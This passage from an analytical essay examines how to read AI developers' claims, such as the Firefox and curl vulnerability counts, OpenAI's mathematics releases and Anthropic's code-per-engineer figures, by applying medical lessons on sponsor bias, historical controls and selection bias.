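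By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and 503 advisories on the software hosting site GitHub, with some flaws appearing in both. Some of the published entries fit flaws that Carlini and colleagues had held back in April, including one in the virtual machine program Firecracker and a second one in the FreeBSD operating system. But the dashboard does not link these entries to the April hashes. Its own ledger of 7,349 hashes was made with a longer version of the hash function, so readers cannot match the two sets. The dashboard also covers only open-source software, whereas some of the April hashes were for flaws in closed products. It therefore confirms that Anthropic disclosed flaws on a large scale, but not that it kept its promise for all 15 hashes.

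Unlike the April list, the new ledger keeps the hash of any finding Anthropic withdraws and marks it, so readers can count the withdrawals. But the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. The hash therefore proves possession of the finding only from the day the hash appeared in the ledger.

### Who paid for the study

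None of the eight questions concerns who paid for the work. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined whether that matters in medicine. Their review for the evidence organisation Cochrane, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

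Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, so obvious flaws in method do not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss some industry bias. A company could, for example, run an otherwise sound trial against a weak competitor. Some of the difference might also arise because companies pay for trials of products they already have reason to think will work.

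The pattern persists in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those co-funded by industry.

Sponsors may also interpret similar results more generously. In Lundh and colleagues' review, sponsored studies were less likely than others to reach conclusions that agreed with their results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, an analysis of animal experiments with cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger benefits in the independent experiments. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, though with numbers this small the difference in conclusions could be chance.

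The 1.27 figure comes from studies of drugs and devices, so it can't be used as a discount for AI case studies. But the medical evidence is a good reason to read a vendor's data separately from its interpretation. Carlini and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the model, reported unflattering data, including the thousands of Linux scans that produced no exploit that worked from another machine. Their estimate of over a thousand critical flaws was an interpretation, and it held up less well.

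### A series with a known denominator

OpenAI published two collections of mathematical results in 2026, only one of which gave a denominator. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems, produced by an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. The $2,000 covers only the successes, as does the $50 figure for the OpenBSD run.

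On 6 October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release from an internal model, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. This time OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced results on about 9% of them.

That rate depends on what counts as a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions would lower the rate to about 6%.

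Errors have made little difference so far. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traced the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. They report that 42% of the manuscripts came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

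The denominator also allows a fairer estimate of cost. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the unsuccessful attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, the cost per problem with a result would be nearly 11 times as high, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Nobody could make that correction for the ten results in August.

Even so, 4,000 is the number of problems, and the number of attempts may be larger. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That leaves open how many attempts the other results took, and whether the model had several tries at the problems it failed to solve. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

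The rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the problems. Mathematicians could expect a similar rate on their own problems only if those resembled the 4,000 in difficulty and subject. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. A harder set of problems could explain the fall to 9% even if the model had not become worse.

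## Comparing with the past: historical controls

OpenAI's two success rates are hard to compare, and the same problem arises whenever a developer measures a new result against an old one. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Anthropic plotted them on a graph of monthly totals and pointed out that 22 was more than all sources together had reported in any month of 2025. The months of 2025 are a historical control, used to estimate what February 2026 would have looked like without Claude.

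When medical researchers compare this year's patients with last year's, they measure a sum:

apparent benefit = real benefit + (how untreated patients do now − how untreated patients did then)

Researchers who use a historical control assume that the part in brackets is zero. They can't check this within the study, because everyone in it now gets the treatment. They can adjust for known differences, such as age. But as *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* argued in 1978, relying on past patients comes close to assuming that you know every factor that determines how patients respond. Researchers rarely do, and they keep discovering new ones.

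### How far the past can mislead

Researchers can estimate the part in brackets if they have given the same treatment in two different periods. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (Peto, Pike and colleagues, 1976) describes 19 such cases, collected by the statistician Stuart Pocock. In each, the same hospitals ran two cancer trials in a row and gave one group in each trial the same treatment. If the two groups differed only by chance, about four of the 19 comparisons should have had a P-value below 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than a fifth of the time. Ten did, and three had a P-value below 0.02, where chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

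The differences could be large. Testing Treatments' *Comparing patients given treatments today with apparently similar patients given other treatments* describes 19 comparisons in advanced lung cancer, probably the same ones. The treatment was identical and the patients had no detectable differences, but death rates in the later groups ranged from 24% lower to 46% higher than in the earlier ones. Unrecorded changes, such as better nursing, and unnoticed differences between the patients may explain some of this.

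Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982), in *Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials*, found that errors from historical controls tended to favour the treatment, so they would not cancel out over many studies. They identified six treatments that researchers had tested with both historical and randomised controls. Of 56 historically controlled studies, 44 (79%) found the treatment better than the control, compared with only 10 of 50 randomised trials (20%). The treated patients fared about equally well under both methods, but the historical controls generally did worse than the randomised ones. Adjusting for known differences between the patients, where the data allowed it, barely changed the results.

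Small randomised trials can miss real benefits, as Sacks and colleagues acknowledged, and this may explain some of the gap between 79% and 20%. But it would not explain why the historical controls did worse. When patients are not assigned by chance, the treatment and control groups often differ from the start. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* found a significant imbalance in at least one factor that predicts recovery in 58.1% of non-randomised studies, compared with 14.0% of randomised trials in which recruiters could not foresee the assignment. Some of those non-randomised studies may not have used historical controls.

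Trials in childhood cancer provide an estimate of the size of the error. To decide how many patients a trial needs, its designers have to predict how the control group will do, usually from past results. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (*Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, 2014) compared these predictions with the actual control group results in 48 randomised comparisons. They reasoned that a historically controlled study would have used the same past results as its control.

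Of the 47 separate control groups, 34 did better than predicted, 12 did worse and one did as predicted. On average, the 47 groups did 3.8 percentage points better than predicted (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 7.0). The new treatments beat the actual control groups by an average of 3.2 points and the predictions by 7.0. In the formula above, 7.0 is the apparent benefit, 3.2 the real benefit and 3.8 the part in brackets, so a historical control would have made the benefit look more than twice as large as it was.

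Doctors can't correct for this by subtracting 3.8 points from every historical comparison, because results in individual control groups ranged from 23 points worse than predicted to 34 points better. The predictions are also just a stand-in for real historical controls. Some designers may have guessed or been deliberately cautious. A researcher who carefully matched past patients might be more accurate.

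### Choosing the control after seeing its results

Even if nothing has changed over time, researchers can get a misleading answer by choosing which past patients to use. Chiam, König and Posch (2026) measured this in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* by simulating randomised trials of 60 patients, in which the researchers could add control patients from up to eight earlier trials, each with 30. The treatment had no effect, so every success was a false positive. The test was designed to produce false positives 2.5% of the time.

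| Earlier control groups used | False positives, no trend over time | False positives, outcomes improving over time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| All eight | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| All except the one that did best | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Only those at or below a set response rate | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| The set most likely to make the new trial succeed | 6.2% | 7.3% |

Using all eight groups of past controls did little harm when outcomes were stable. Picking the most favourable set raised the false positive rate to about two and a half times the intended level, and to nearly three times if outcomes had also been improving. The simulated researchers used a statistical method that gives past controls less weight when they disagree with the new ones, but this could not correct for the groups the researchers had left out.

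Chiam and colleagues also reanalysed a real trial of secukinumab, a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Fourteen of 24 patients responded to the drug and one of six to the placebo. The trial alone fell just short of their standard of proof. When they added placebo patients from all eight earlier trials, it met the standard, with an estimated benefit of 33.5 percentage points. When they added placebo patients from only the most favourable earlier trial, the estimate rose to 44.4 points.

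Researchers seldom need to be dishonest to skew a comparison with past trials, because they often have a respectable reason to leave a trial out, such as its age or a slightly different measure of success. AI developers have similar freedom, since they usually choose the baseline period and the unit of counting after they know the new result.

### A treatment that spread on historical evidence

In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors began treating breast cancer with doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy the bone marrow. They collected some of the patient's marrow or blood stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. Peters and colleagues gave this treatment to 85 women whose cancer had reached at least ten lymph nodes, and reported the results in *High-dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow support as consolidation after standard-dose adjuvant therapy for high-risk primary breast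 cancer* (1993). They estimated that 72% would be alive and free of relapse after two and a half years. For similar women given ordinary chemotherapy in other, mostly earlier trials, the figure was 38% to 52%.

A gap of at least 20 points looked too large to ignore, and tens of thousands of women eventually had the treatment. But doctors gave it only to women who were fit enough to survive it and whose cancer, after a thorough search, showed no signs of having spread further. Women in the comparison trials had not necessarily passed the same tests.

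Peters and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, which they reported in 2005. After five years, 61% of the women given the high dose were free of relapse, compared with 58% of those given a lower dose that needed no transplant. The difference could easily have arisen by chance. Overall survival was 71% in both groups, and 33 women had died from the effects of the high-dose treatment.

### The Will Rogers phenomenon

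Extra scans can make results look better even if doctors treat every patient as before. Suppose four patients with early-stage cancer live for 60, 50, 40 and 18 months, an average of 42. Three with advanced cancer live for 10, 6 and 2 months, an average of 6. A new scanner then shows that the cancer had already spread in the patient who lives 18 months, so doctors reclassify that patient as advanced. The early-stage average rises to 50 months and the advanced average to 9, although no patient lives any longer.

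Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) named this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American humorist credited with joking that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. They compared lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had better six-month survival at every stage of the disease. When they grouped the patients by symptoms, which scans could not change, survival was similar in the two periods.

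The same thing can happen with software flaws. As the curl project raises its threshold for a vulnerability, for example, it reclassifies the mildest vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs, but they are probably more serious than most ordinary bugs. The average seriousness of both categories rises, so anyone comparing this year's vulnerabilities with last year's might conclude that a new model finds more serious flaws.

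### When doctors accept historical controls

Peto and colleagues were wary of historical controls. They put the chance of a substantial bias at 5% or 10% at least, so no such comparison can justify a P-value below 0.05, whatever the calculation gives. But they thought a comparison with past patients could be enough if a new treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. They also saw a use for it when a doctor is already convinced that a treatment works, because the doctor cannot ethically assign the treatment at random and has no other comparison available.

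They also wanted researchers to use past results more often to check randomised trials. If a new drug beats its control group, but that group did much worse than such patients normally do, the drug's success is probably a fluke. Readers can check AI comparisons in the same way. If a new model beats an old one in a developer's test, but the old one did far worse than in earlier tests of the same kind, the developer may have set the old model up badly.

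Another argument for historical controls is that a rare disease may have too few patients for an adequately sized randomised trial. Burger, Gerlinger and colleagues (2022), who include industry, academic and regulatory statisticians, write that both companies and regulators see a role for external controls (control patients from outside the trial) when randomisation is impossible.

A compromise is to start a randomised trial and add past patients to the control group only if they resemble the new controls. Wied, Posch and Hilgers (2024), in *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data*, illustrate this with an imaginary trial for Friedreich's ataxia, a rare inherited disease of the nervous system. An ordinary randomised trial would need 328 patients. In their design, researchers first randomise 192 and compare the 96 new controls with 500 past patients from a registry.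 If the two groups are similar enough, the researchers combine them and stop recruiting, having enrolled 136 fewer patients than an ordinary trial needs. If not, they discard the registry data and recruit the remaining patients. Wied and colleagues recommend this design only in exceptional cases where there is already good reason to expect the groups to match.

Regulators accept historical controls on similar terms. According to Chiam and colleagues, the international guideline ICH E10 allows external controls "only in limited circumstances", typically when researchers expect a large effect clearly due to the drug and the disease's usual course is well known. The US Food and Drug Administration set out its position in the draft guidance *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023). AgencyIQ's *Regulators, stakeholders weigh in on external controls for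 oncology trials* reports that the agency decides case by case and may accept historical data if the disease is well defined and does not improve on its own.

To keep companies from choosing a favourable control, the draft also recommends that they settle the control group, the rules for including patients and the analysis before the trial starts, as CenterWatch's *FDA Guidance Allows Alternative Data Sources for External Control Arms* explains. Under a British draft from 2025, companies would also fix their choice of comparison data in advance. In January 2026 the US agency issued another draft, on Bayesian methods, which can combine earlier data with new results. HLC's *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic* notes that companies must justify how they use the earlier data and show that it will not bias the result.

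In practice the FDA has sometimes been more flexible. BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion around external controls* reports that the agency has encouraged developers of cell and gene therapies to consider external controls, and that it let the company Praxis replace a blinded trial of an epilepsy drug with one that compares patients with their own condition before treatment.

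### Pocock's conditions applied to Firefox

In 1976 Pocock proposed six conditions for an acceptable historical control. Wied and colleagues consider them strict but still sound, and advise researchers to depart from them only for a stated reason. A reader can apply the conditions to Anthropic's Firefox comparison by treating the browser's code as the patient, the search with Claude as the new treatment, and the ordinary searches of 2025 as the standard treatment.

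**The standard treatment must be precisely defined and the same in both groups.** Anthropic's baseline fails this condition because it combines every source of reports in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that its security team looks for bugs by manual inspection and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual input until something breaks. Outsiders also send in reports. Anthropic does not say how much work this took in 2025. The baseline may also include bugs found with AI, since Mozilla had been experimenting with language models for several years, though too many false alarms made the early attempts impractical.

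**The earlier group must come from a study with the same entry requirements.** For software, this means that both searches could cover the same code. Anthropic's researchers started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, partly because they could analyse it separately from the rest of the browser. They then moved on to other areas and scanned nearly 6,000 files in all. The reports from 2025 could come from anywhere in Firefox, so this condition is only partly met.

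**Both groups must be assessed in the same way.** Mozilla decided what counted as a vulnerability in both years, which is a strength of the comparison. The counts are more of a problem, because the two companies' graphs disagree. Mozilla's own graph shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, so Claude's 22 would be about an ordinary month's work. On Anthropic's graph, Claude's 22 exceed the total for every month of that year.

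The two baselines evidently count different things. Mozilla counts each security bug when it ships the fix. Anthropic counts reported vulnerabilities and calls its own 22 findings CVEs, so its monthly totals are probably CVEs too. Mozilla was still grouping bugs it found itself under shared CVEs (three CVEs covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150), but it normally gave each bug from Anthropic its own CVE. A bug could therefore add one to Anthropic's total if Claude found it, but only a fraction of that if Mozilla's engineers did.

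Mozilla's graph still shows a clear increase, to between 60 and 70 fixes in February 2026. But if all 22 of Claude's vulnerabilities were among them, the remaining 40 to 50 or so are also well above the 2025 level. Some may come from Anthropic's other reports, since it submitted 112 in total. Any that came from elsewhere would mean February was going to be unusual even without Claude.

**The patients must have similar characteristics.** Anthropic's comparison meets this condition better than the others, because a browser's code changes much less from one year to the next than the patients in a hospital do. Some of the bugs Mozilla later fixed were 15 or 20 years old. If anything, Claude had the harder task, because people had already found and fixed some of the easier flaws in 2025.

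**The same organisation and investigators must have run both studies.** Mozilla's engineers assessed the reports in both years, but Anthropic's researchers ran the new search. They gave Claude tools to check whether a suspected flaw was real. The results therefore reflect the researchers' skill and their harness as well as the model.

**There must be no other reason to expect different results.** Extra effort is one such reason. Anthropic picked Firefox as a hard test and searched it intensively for two weeks. After the first few reports, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to submit everything in bulk without confirming each finding. Another team putting in the same effort with an older model might also have reported more bugs than Mozilla receives in an ordinary month.

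This also affects Anthropic's other comparison. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. At that year's average rate, Mozilla would fix about three in two weeks. Claude found nearly five times as many, but this compares a concentrated campaign with an average fortnight.

Anthropic had begun with a test that avoided several of these problems. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 old versions of Firefox and asked it to find vulnerabilities that people had already discovered there, so the model and the people were searching the same code for the same flaws. The model found a high percentage of them. But some of the answers may have been in its training data, so Anthropic switched to looking for unknown flaws and lost the better baseline.

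## Before-and-after comparisons when tools, effort and focus also change

Two months after Anthropic's search, Mozilla provided a closer baseline than the months of 2025. *The zero-days are numbered*, a post by Mozilla's security team, reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It also mentions the 22 fixes that came from Anthropic's search with Opus 4.6.

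The two figures make a better before-and-after comparison than Anthropic's graph because the browser was the same, little time had passed, and Mozilla judged the bugs both times. But almost everything else changed along with the model, so the rise from 22 to 271 can't be attributed to the model alone.

### What changed between the two rounds

In the first round, Opus 4.6 took twenty minutes to report a flaw in the JavaScript engine. According to Anthropic, three of its researchers checked the flaw before the team filed a report, and by then the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Human checking was the slow part, which is why Mozilla's offer to take reports in bulk helped so much. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* adds that some of the 90 reports that were not vulnerabilities overlapped with what fuzzing usually finds, though the model also found kinds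 of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

For the second round, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness on top of their fuzzing system. They first ran it with Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and an escape lets an attacker who has taken over that process reach the rest of the browser. The engineers watched the early runs live and adjusted the prompts and logic. Then they ran many searches in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each assigned to one file. They also built a pipeline for choosing targets, discarding duplicates, assessing bugs and shipping fixes. When Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it could put the model straight into a system its engineers had already tuned with Opus 4.6.

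| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Harness | Anthropic's, with tools for checking suspected flaws | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing system |
| Operator | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's engineers |
| Budget | Two weeks, cost of the search not stated | Neither time nor cost stated |
| Target | JavaScript engine first, nearly 6,000 files in all | Files and functions picked by people and automated signals, with sandbox escapes an early goal |
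| Staffing | A team of researchers, with Mozilla's engineers fixing the bugs | Over 100 people contributing code |
| Counting rule | 22 bugs, normally one CVE each | 271 bugs, grouped under three shared CVEs |
| Code version | Firefox before the first round's fixes | Firefox after most of those fixes |

The change of harness may matter less than it seems. Mozilla's first prompts resembled Anthropic's, and the core instruction stayed much the same throughout: there is a bug in this part of the code, so find it and build a test that triggers it. Most of the later work went into running that instruction on a large scale. Some of the new harness's apparent benefit may therefore come from extra effort, but this is hard to judge because neither company published the number of runs.

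The change of target could matter a lot. Sandbox escapes are hard to find by fuzzing, so years of fuzzing had probably left more of them behind. Any capable model might therefore find more bugs by looking for sandbox escapes than by searching a part of the browser that fuzzers had already covered well. To look for escapes, the model could rewrite the part of Firefox that runs inside the sandbox, which imitates an attacker who already controls it. At least four of Mozilla's 12 public bug reports describe ways out of a sandbox.

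Staffing also affects the count. The 271 are bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and a bug isn't counted until somebody has written and reviewed a patch. Mozilla advised other teams that they might need to "reprioritize everything else" to keep up. With a tenth of the people, Mozilla would have fixed the same bugs over many releases, and the count for that release would have been much smaller.

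Counting CVEs instead of bugs could have reversed the result, because the first round produced 22 CVEs and the second only three, which also cover 45 bugs that were not among the 271. Counting bugs is fairer. Differences in severity explain almost none of the increase. Mozilla rated 14 of the first 22 bugs and 180 of the 271 as high severity, so the number of high-severity bugs rose by a factor of 12.9, slightly more than the total.

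### Where April's 423 fixes came from

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across its April releases, which included Firefox 150, and published a breakdown, which few vendors do. For the last three internal categories, it said only that each made up roughly a third of 111 bugs.

| How the bug was found | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
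| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

In April, fuzzing and other techniques that did not use Mythos Preview or the rest of the AI pipeline led to about 37 fixes. That is more than the 20 to 30 security bugs a month that Mozilla fixed from all sources in 2025.

In epidemiology, a negative control is an outcome that the treatment should not affect. If it changes anyway, something other than the treatment is responsible. Here the obvious candidates are effort and focus, because Mozilla had put so many people on security work. The check is rough, because a single month can include a backlog and AI findings may have shown engineers where to aim their fuzzers. But it suggests that the count would have risen by at least a fifth without the pipeline, and probably by more, since the 2025 totals also include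 outside reports.

The 41 outside reports alone also exceeded the usual monthly total for 2025. Mozilla and other projects had seen such reports rise significantly over several months, presumably because outside researchers were using AI too.

The breakdown doesn't show how many bugs Opus 4.6 would have found with Mozilla's new harness, the same effort and the same code, which is the figure that would settle the question. The roughly 37 bugs found by other models aren't a substitute, because Mozilla doesn't say which models found them or how many runs each model had. A bug that both an older model and Mythos Preview could find also appears only once in the total.

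Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) gives the nearest hint. In it, the security team wrote that it had found "dozens of additional vulnerabilities" after Anthropic's first reports. The team didn't name the model, but it had started with Opus 4.6. If "dozens" means 24 to 100, then 271 is roughly three to eleven times as many. Even that range would not measure the effect of the model alone, because some of the dozens probably came from small trials while the engineers were still adjusting the harness.

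### Dividing up a twelvefold increase

If M is the missing figure, the increase splits into two parts:

271 / 22 = (M / 22) × (271 / M)

The left side is 12.3. On the right, M / 22 is the increase that the new harness, effort and focus would have produced with the old model, and 271 / M is the increase from replacing the model.

If the new harness alone would have doubled the count, the extra effort would have tripled it, and the new focus would have raised it by half, then together they would have multiplied it by 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. M would be 198, and the model's factor would be 271 / 198, or about 1.4. These three multipliers are invented, though none is outlandish, and other assumptions give very different answers.

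| Harness | Effort | Focus | M | Left for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 12.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 44 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 198 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 396 | 0.7 |

The assumptions in the bottom row imply that the new model is worse than the old one, which is hard to believe, so those factors are probably too large. But readers can't tell from the published counts whether 6.2 or 1.4 is closer to the truth, and the difference might change a company's decision about whether to pay for the new model.

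### Why the factors need not multiply

The calculation also treats the factors as independent, so tripling the effort triples the count whatever the model or target, which is rarely true of bug searches.

Suppose one run has probability pᵢ of finding bug number i. The chance that at least one of k independent runs finds it is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, the formula for at least one success again. Adding this up over all the bugs gives the expected number of distinct bugs found:

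expected number = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Effort raises k. Focus decides which bugs are in the sum. The model and the harness both change the pᵢ.

A hypothetical program has 100 easy bugs, 100 medium ones and 100 hard ones. Each run has a 10% chance of finding any given easy bug, a 1% chance for a medium one and a 0.1% chance for a hard one.

| Runs | Easy bugs found | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
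| 10 | 65 | 10 | 1 | 76 |
| 30 | 96 | 26 | 3 | 125 |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 10 | 173 |
| 300 | 100 | 95 | 26 | 221 |

Going from 10 runs to 30 increases the total by about 65%, but going from 100 to 300 increases it by only 28%, because many of the later runs find the same bugs again. An effort factor of 3 would therefore take far more than three times as many runs on the same code. But runs on files that nobody has searched add new bugs to the total, and Mozilla's engineers gave each search its own file. How quickly the engineers' returns fell depends on how often they went back to the same files.

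The formula also shows why a total cannot separate the model's contribution from the effort. When the chances are small, doubling every pᵢ has almost the same effect as doubling k. A developer will therefore report about the same number whether they use a new model that is twice as likely to find each bug or run the old model twice as often. The exception is a bug for which the old model's pᵢ is zero, since it would not find that bug in any number of runs.

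The harness's effect may also depend on the model. Mozilla's harness dismisses suspected bugs that the model can't reproduce with a working test. A model that is good at spotting bugs would gain a lot from it if it were also good at writing tests, but little if it were bad at writing them. The table below shows how this might look, using the real counts for the two rounds and made-up numbers for the other two combinations of model and harness.

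| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 22 | 66 (invented) |
| Mythos Preview | 44 (invented) | 271 |

In this example, replacing the model doubles the count in the old harness but quadruples it in the new one. Replacing the harness triples the count with the old model and raises it about sixfold with the new one. So the model's contribution depends on the harness. A team that already has a harness like Mozilla's should expect the new model to quadruple its count, and a team with a simpler one should expect it to double.

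### What Mozilla saw when it swapped models

Mozilla wrote that it got better results because the models had become a lot more capable and its engineers had dramatically improved their techniques for steering, scaling and combining them. It did not say how much each change contributed.

The case study does include some evidence about the model alone. Once the pipeline was in place, the engineers could swap models easily, and they found that upgrades improved the whole system. Newer models were better at finding potential bugs, building test cases to demonstrate them, and explaining what was wrong and why it mattered. Improvements at successive stages compound. If a new model were 50% better at spotting bugs and 50% better at demonstrating the ones it spotted, 2.25 times as many bugs would pass both stages.

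This observation is better evidence of the model's contribution than the ratio of 12.3, because the engineers changed the model and kept the pipeline. But Mozilla published no counts for it. The engineers presumably knew which model they were using, and they kept improving the pipeline, so a later model may have had a better version of it. The observation makes it likely that the new model helped, but doesn't show how much.

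The false alarms in Mozilla's early experiments are harder to interpret because the models it used then, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, only read the code. The later harness let a model run tests and discard its own mistakes, which might have removed some of the older models' false alarms too.

### How earlier searches can hide an improvement

In the examples so far, the other changes have mostly made the new model look better, but they can also make it look worse, as happened with curl in May 2026. Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the maintainers a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, the maintainers accepted only one and rated it low severity. Three of the others were issues that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary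 bug.

Earlier AI tools, including Zeropath, AISLE and OpenAI's Codex, had helped the curl project find 200 to 300 issues, a dozen or more of them confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that "this setup" was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Depletion distorts this comparison because the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. The effect can be strong. In the imaginary program with 300 bugs, the first 100 runs find 173 bugs, and the maintainers fix them all. Another 100 runs of exactly the same system would then find only about 32. A new model with twice the chance of finding each remaining bug would find about 48, which is less than a third of the original 173, so comparing the counts would make the better model look worse.

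The effort also differed, since Mythos Preview had one scan, whereas the earlier results came from several tools over many months. Running every tool on the same earlier version of curl would have given them all the same bugs to find, but it would not have equalized the effort.

Stenberg recognised some of this, noting that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. He was right to conclude that the scan provides no evidence that Mythos Preview, in that setup, was better than the earlier tools. His broader conclusion, that the claims about the model were mostly marketing, doesn't follow, because a much better model might also have found just one minor vulnerability in code that so many others had searched.

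SecurityWeek collected replies from both sides, including some from security specialists who thought the result reflected well on curl because it was so thoroughly tested that little remained to find. This is a good reason not to count the scan against the model, but it doesn't count in the model's favour either. More vulnerabilities did turn up in November, when Anthropic's scanner reported the five that the maintainers initially confirmed, although some of those may have been in newer code.

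Others argued that Mythos Preview should have found more if Anthropic's claims were true, and one commenter thought it highly improbable that the model had found the only vulnerability left. The November results support that commenter, but a search can miss bugs and still be better than earlier ones. Erik Cabetas of Include Security made a potentially stronger point, that several organisations with access to the model had told him their results were similar to curl's. If their code had been through fewer AI searches than curl's, depletion would be a weaker explanation for those results. To judge that, a reader would need to know what the organisations had scanned, how, and which tools they had used before.

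Defenders of the model also pointed to Firefox. Mythos Preview had fewer bugs to find there too, since Mozilla had already fixed most of the bugs from the first round and dozens more. But Firefox still had plenty left. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified another 81 vulnerabilities in the browser, which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Comparing the 81 with Mythos Preview's 271 would not be a fair way to rank the models, because GPT-6 Cyber searched later, after Mozilla had fixed hundreds of bugs, and OpenAI's researchers ran that search themselves. Mythos Preview might also have found the 81 with more runs on the right files.

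### Forty-five times as much code

The same questions apply when a company measures its own staff. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines of code merged into the company's codebase per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026. The four flat years provide an unusually good baseline. They make it unlikely that the rise merely continued an older trend, so AI tools as a whole very probably caused most of it.

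How much of the increase came from better models is a separate question. Anthropic links the first rise to when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. That is at least partly a change of harness. It links the second to models working alone for longer, which depends on the model, the harness and how much computing the company will pay for. Every row of the table used for Firefox has an entry for this case too.

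| | 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude models of 2024 | Claude models of 2026 |
| Harness | Claude suggested code for people to copy | Claude runs code and works alone for long periods |
| Operator | Engineers wrote nearly all the code | Engineers increasingly direct and review |
| Budget | Little computing spent on writing code | Probably far more per engineer |
| Target | The products of 2024 | Also newer products, such as Claude Code |
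| Staffing | A smaller engineering staff | A larger one, with a different mix of people |
| Counting rule | Amount of code, nearly all written by people | Amount of code, mostly written by Claude |
| Code version | An earlier codebase | One with nearly two more years of work in it |

The counting rule is the most serious problem, because the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. If a model writes three lines where an engineer would have written one, the count triples but the product is no better. Building new products also tends to take more lines than maintaining old ones.

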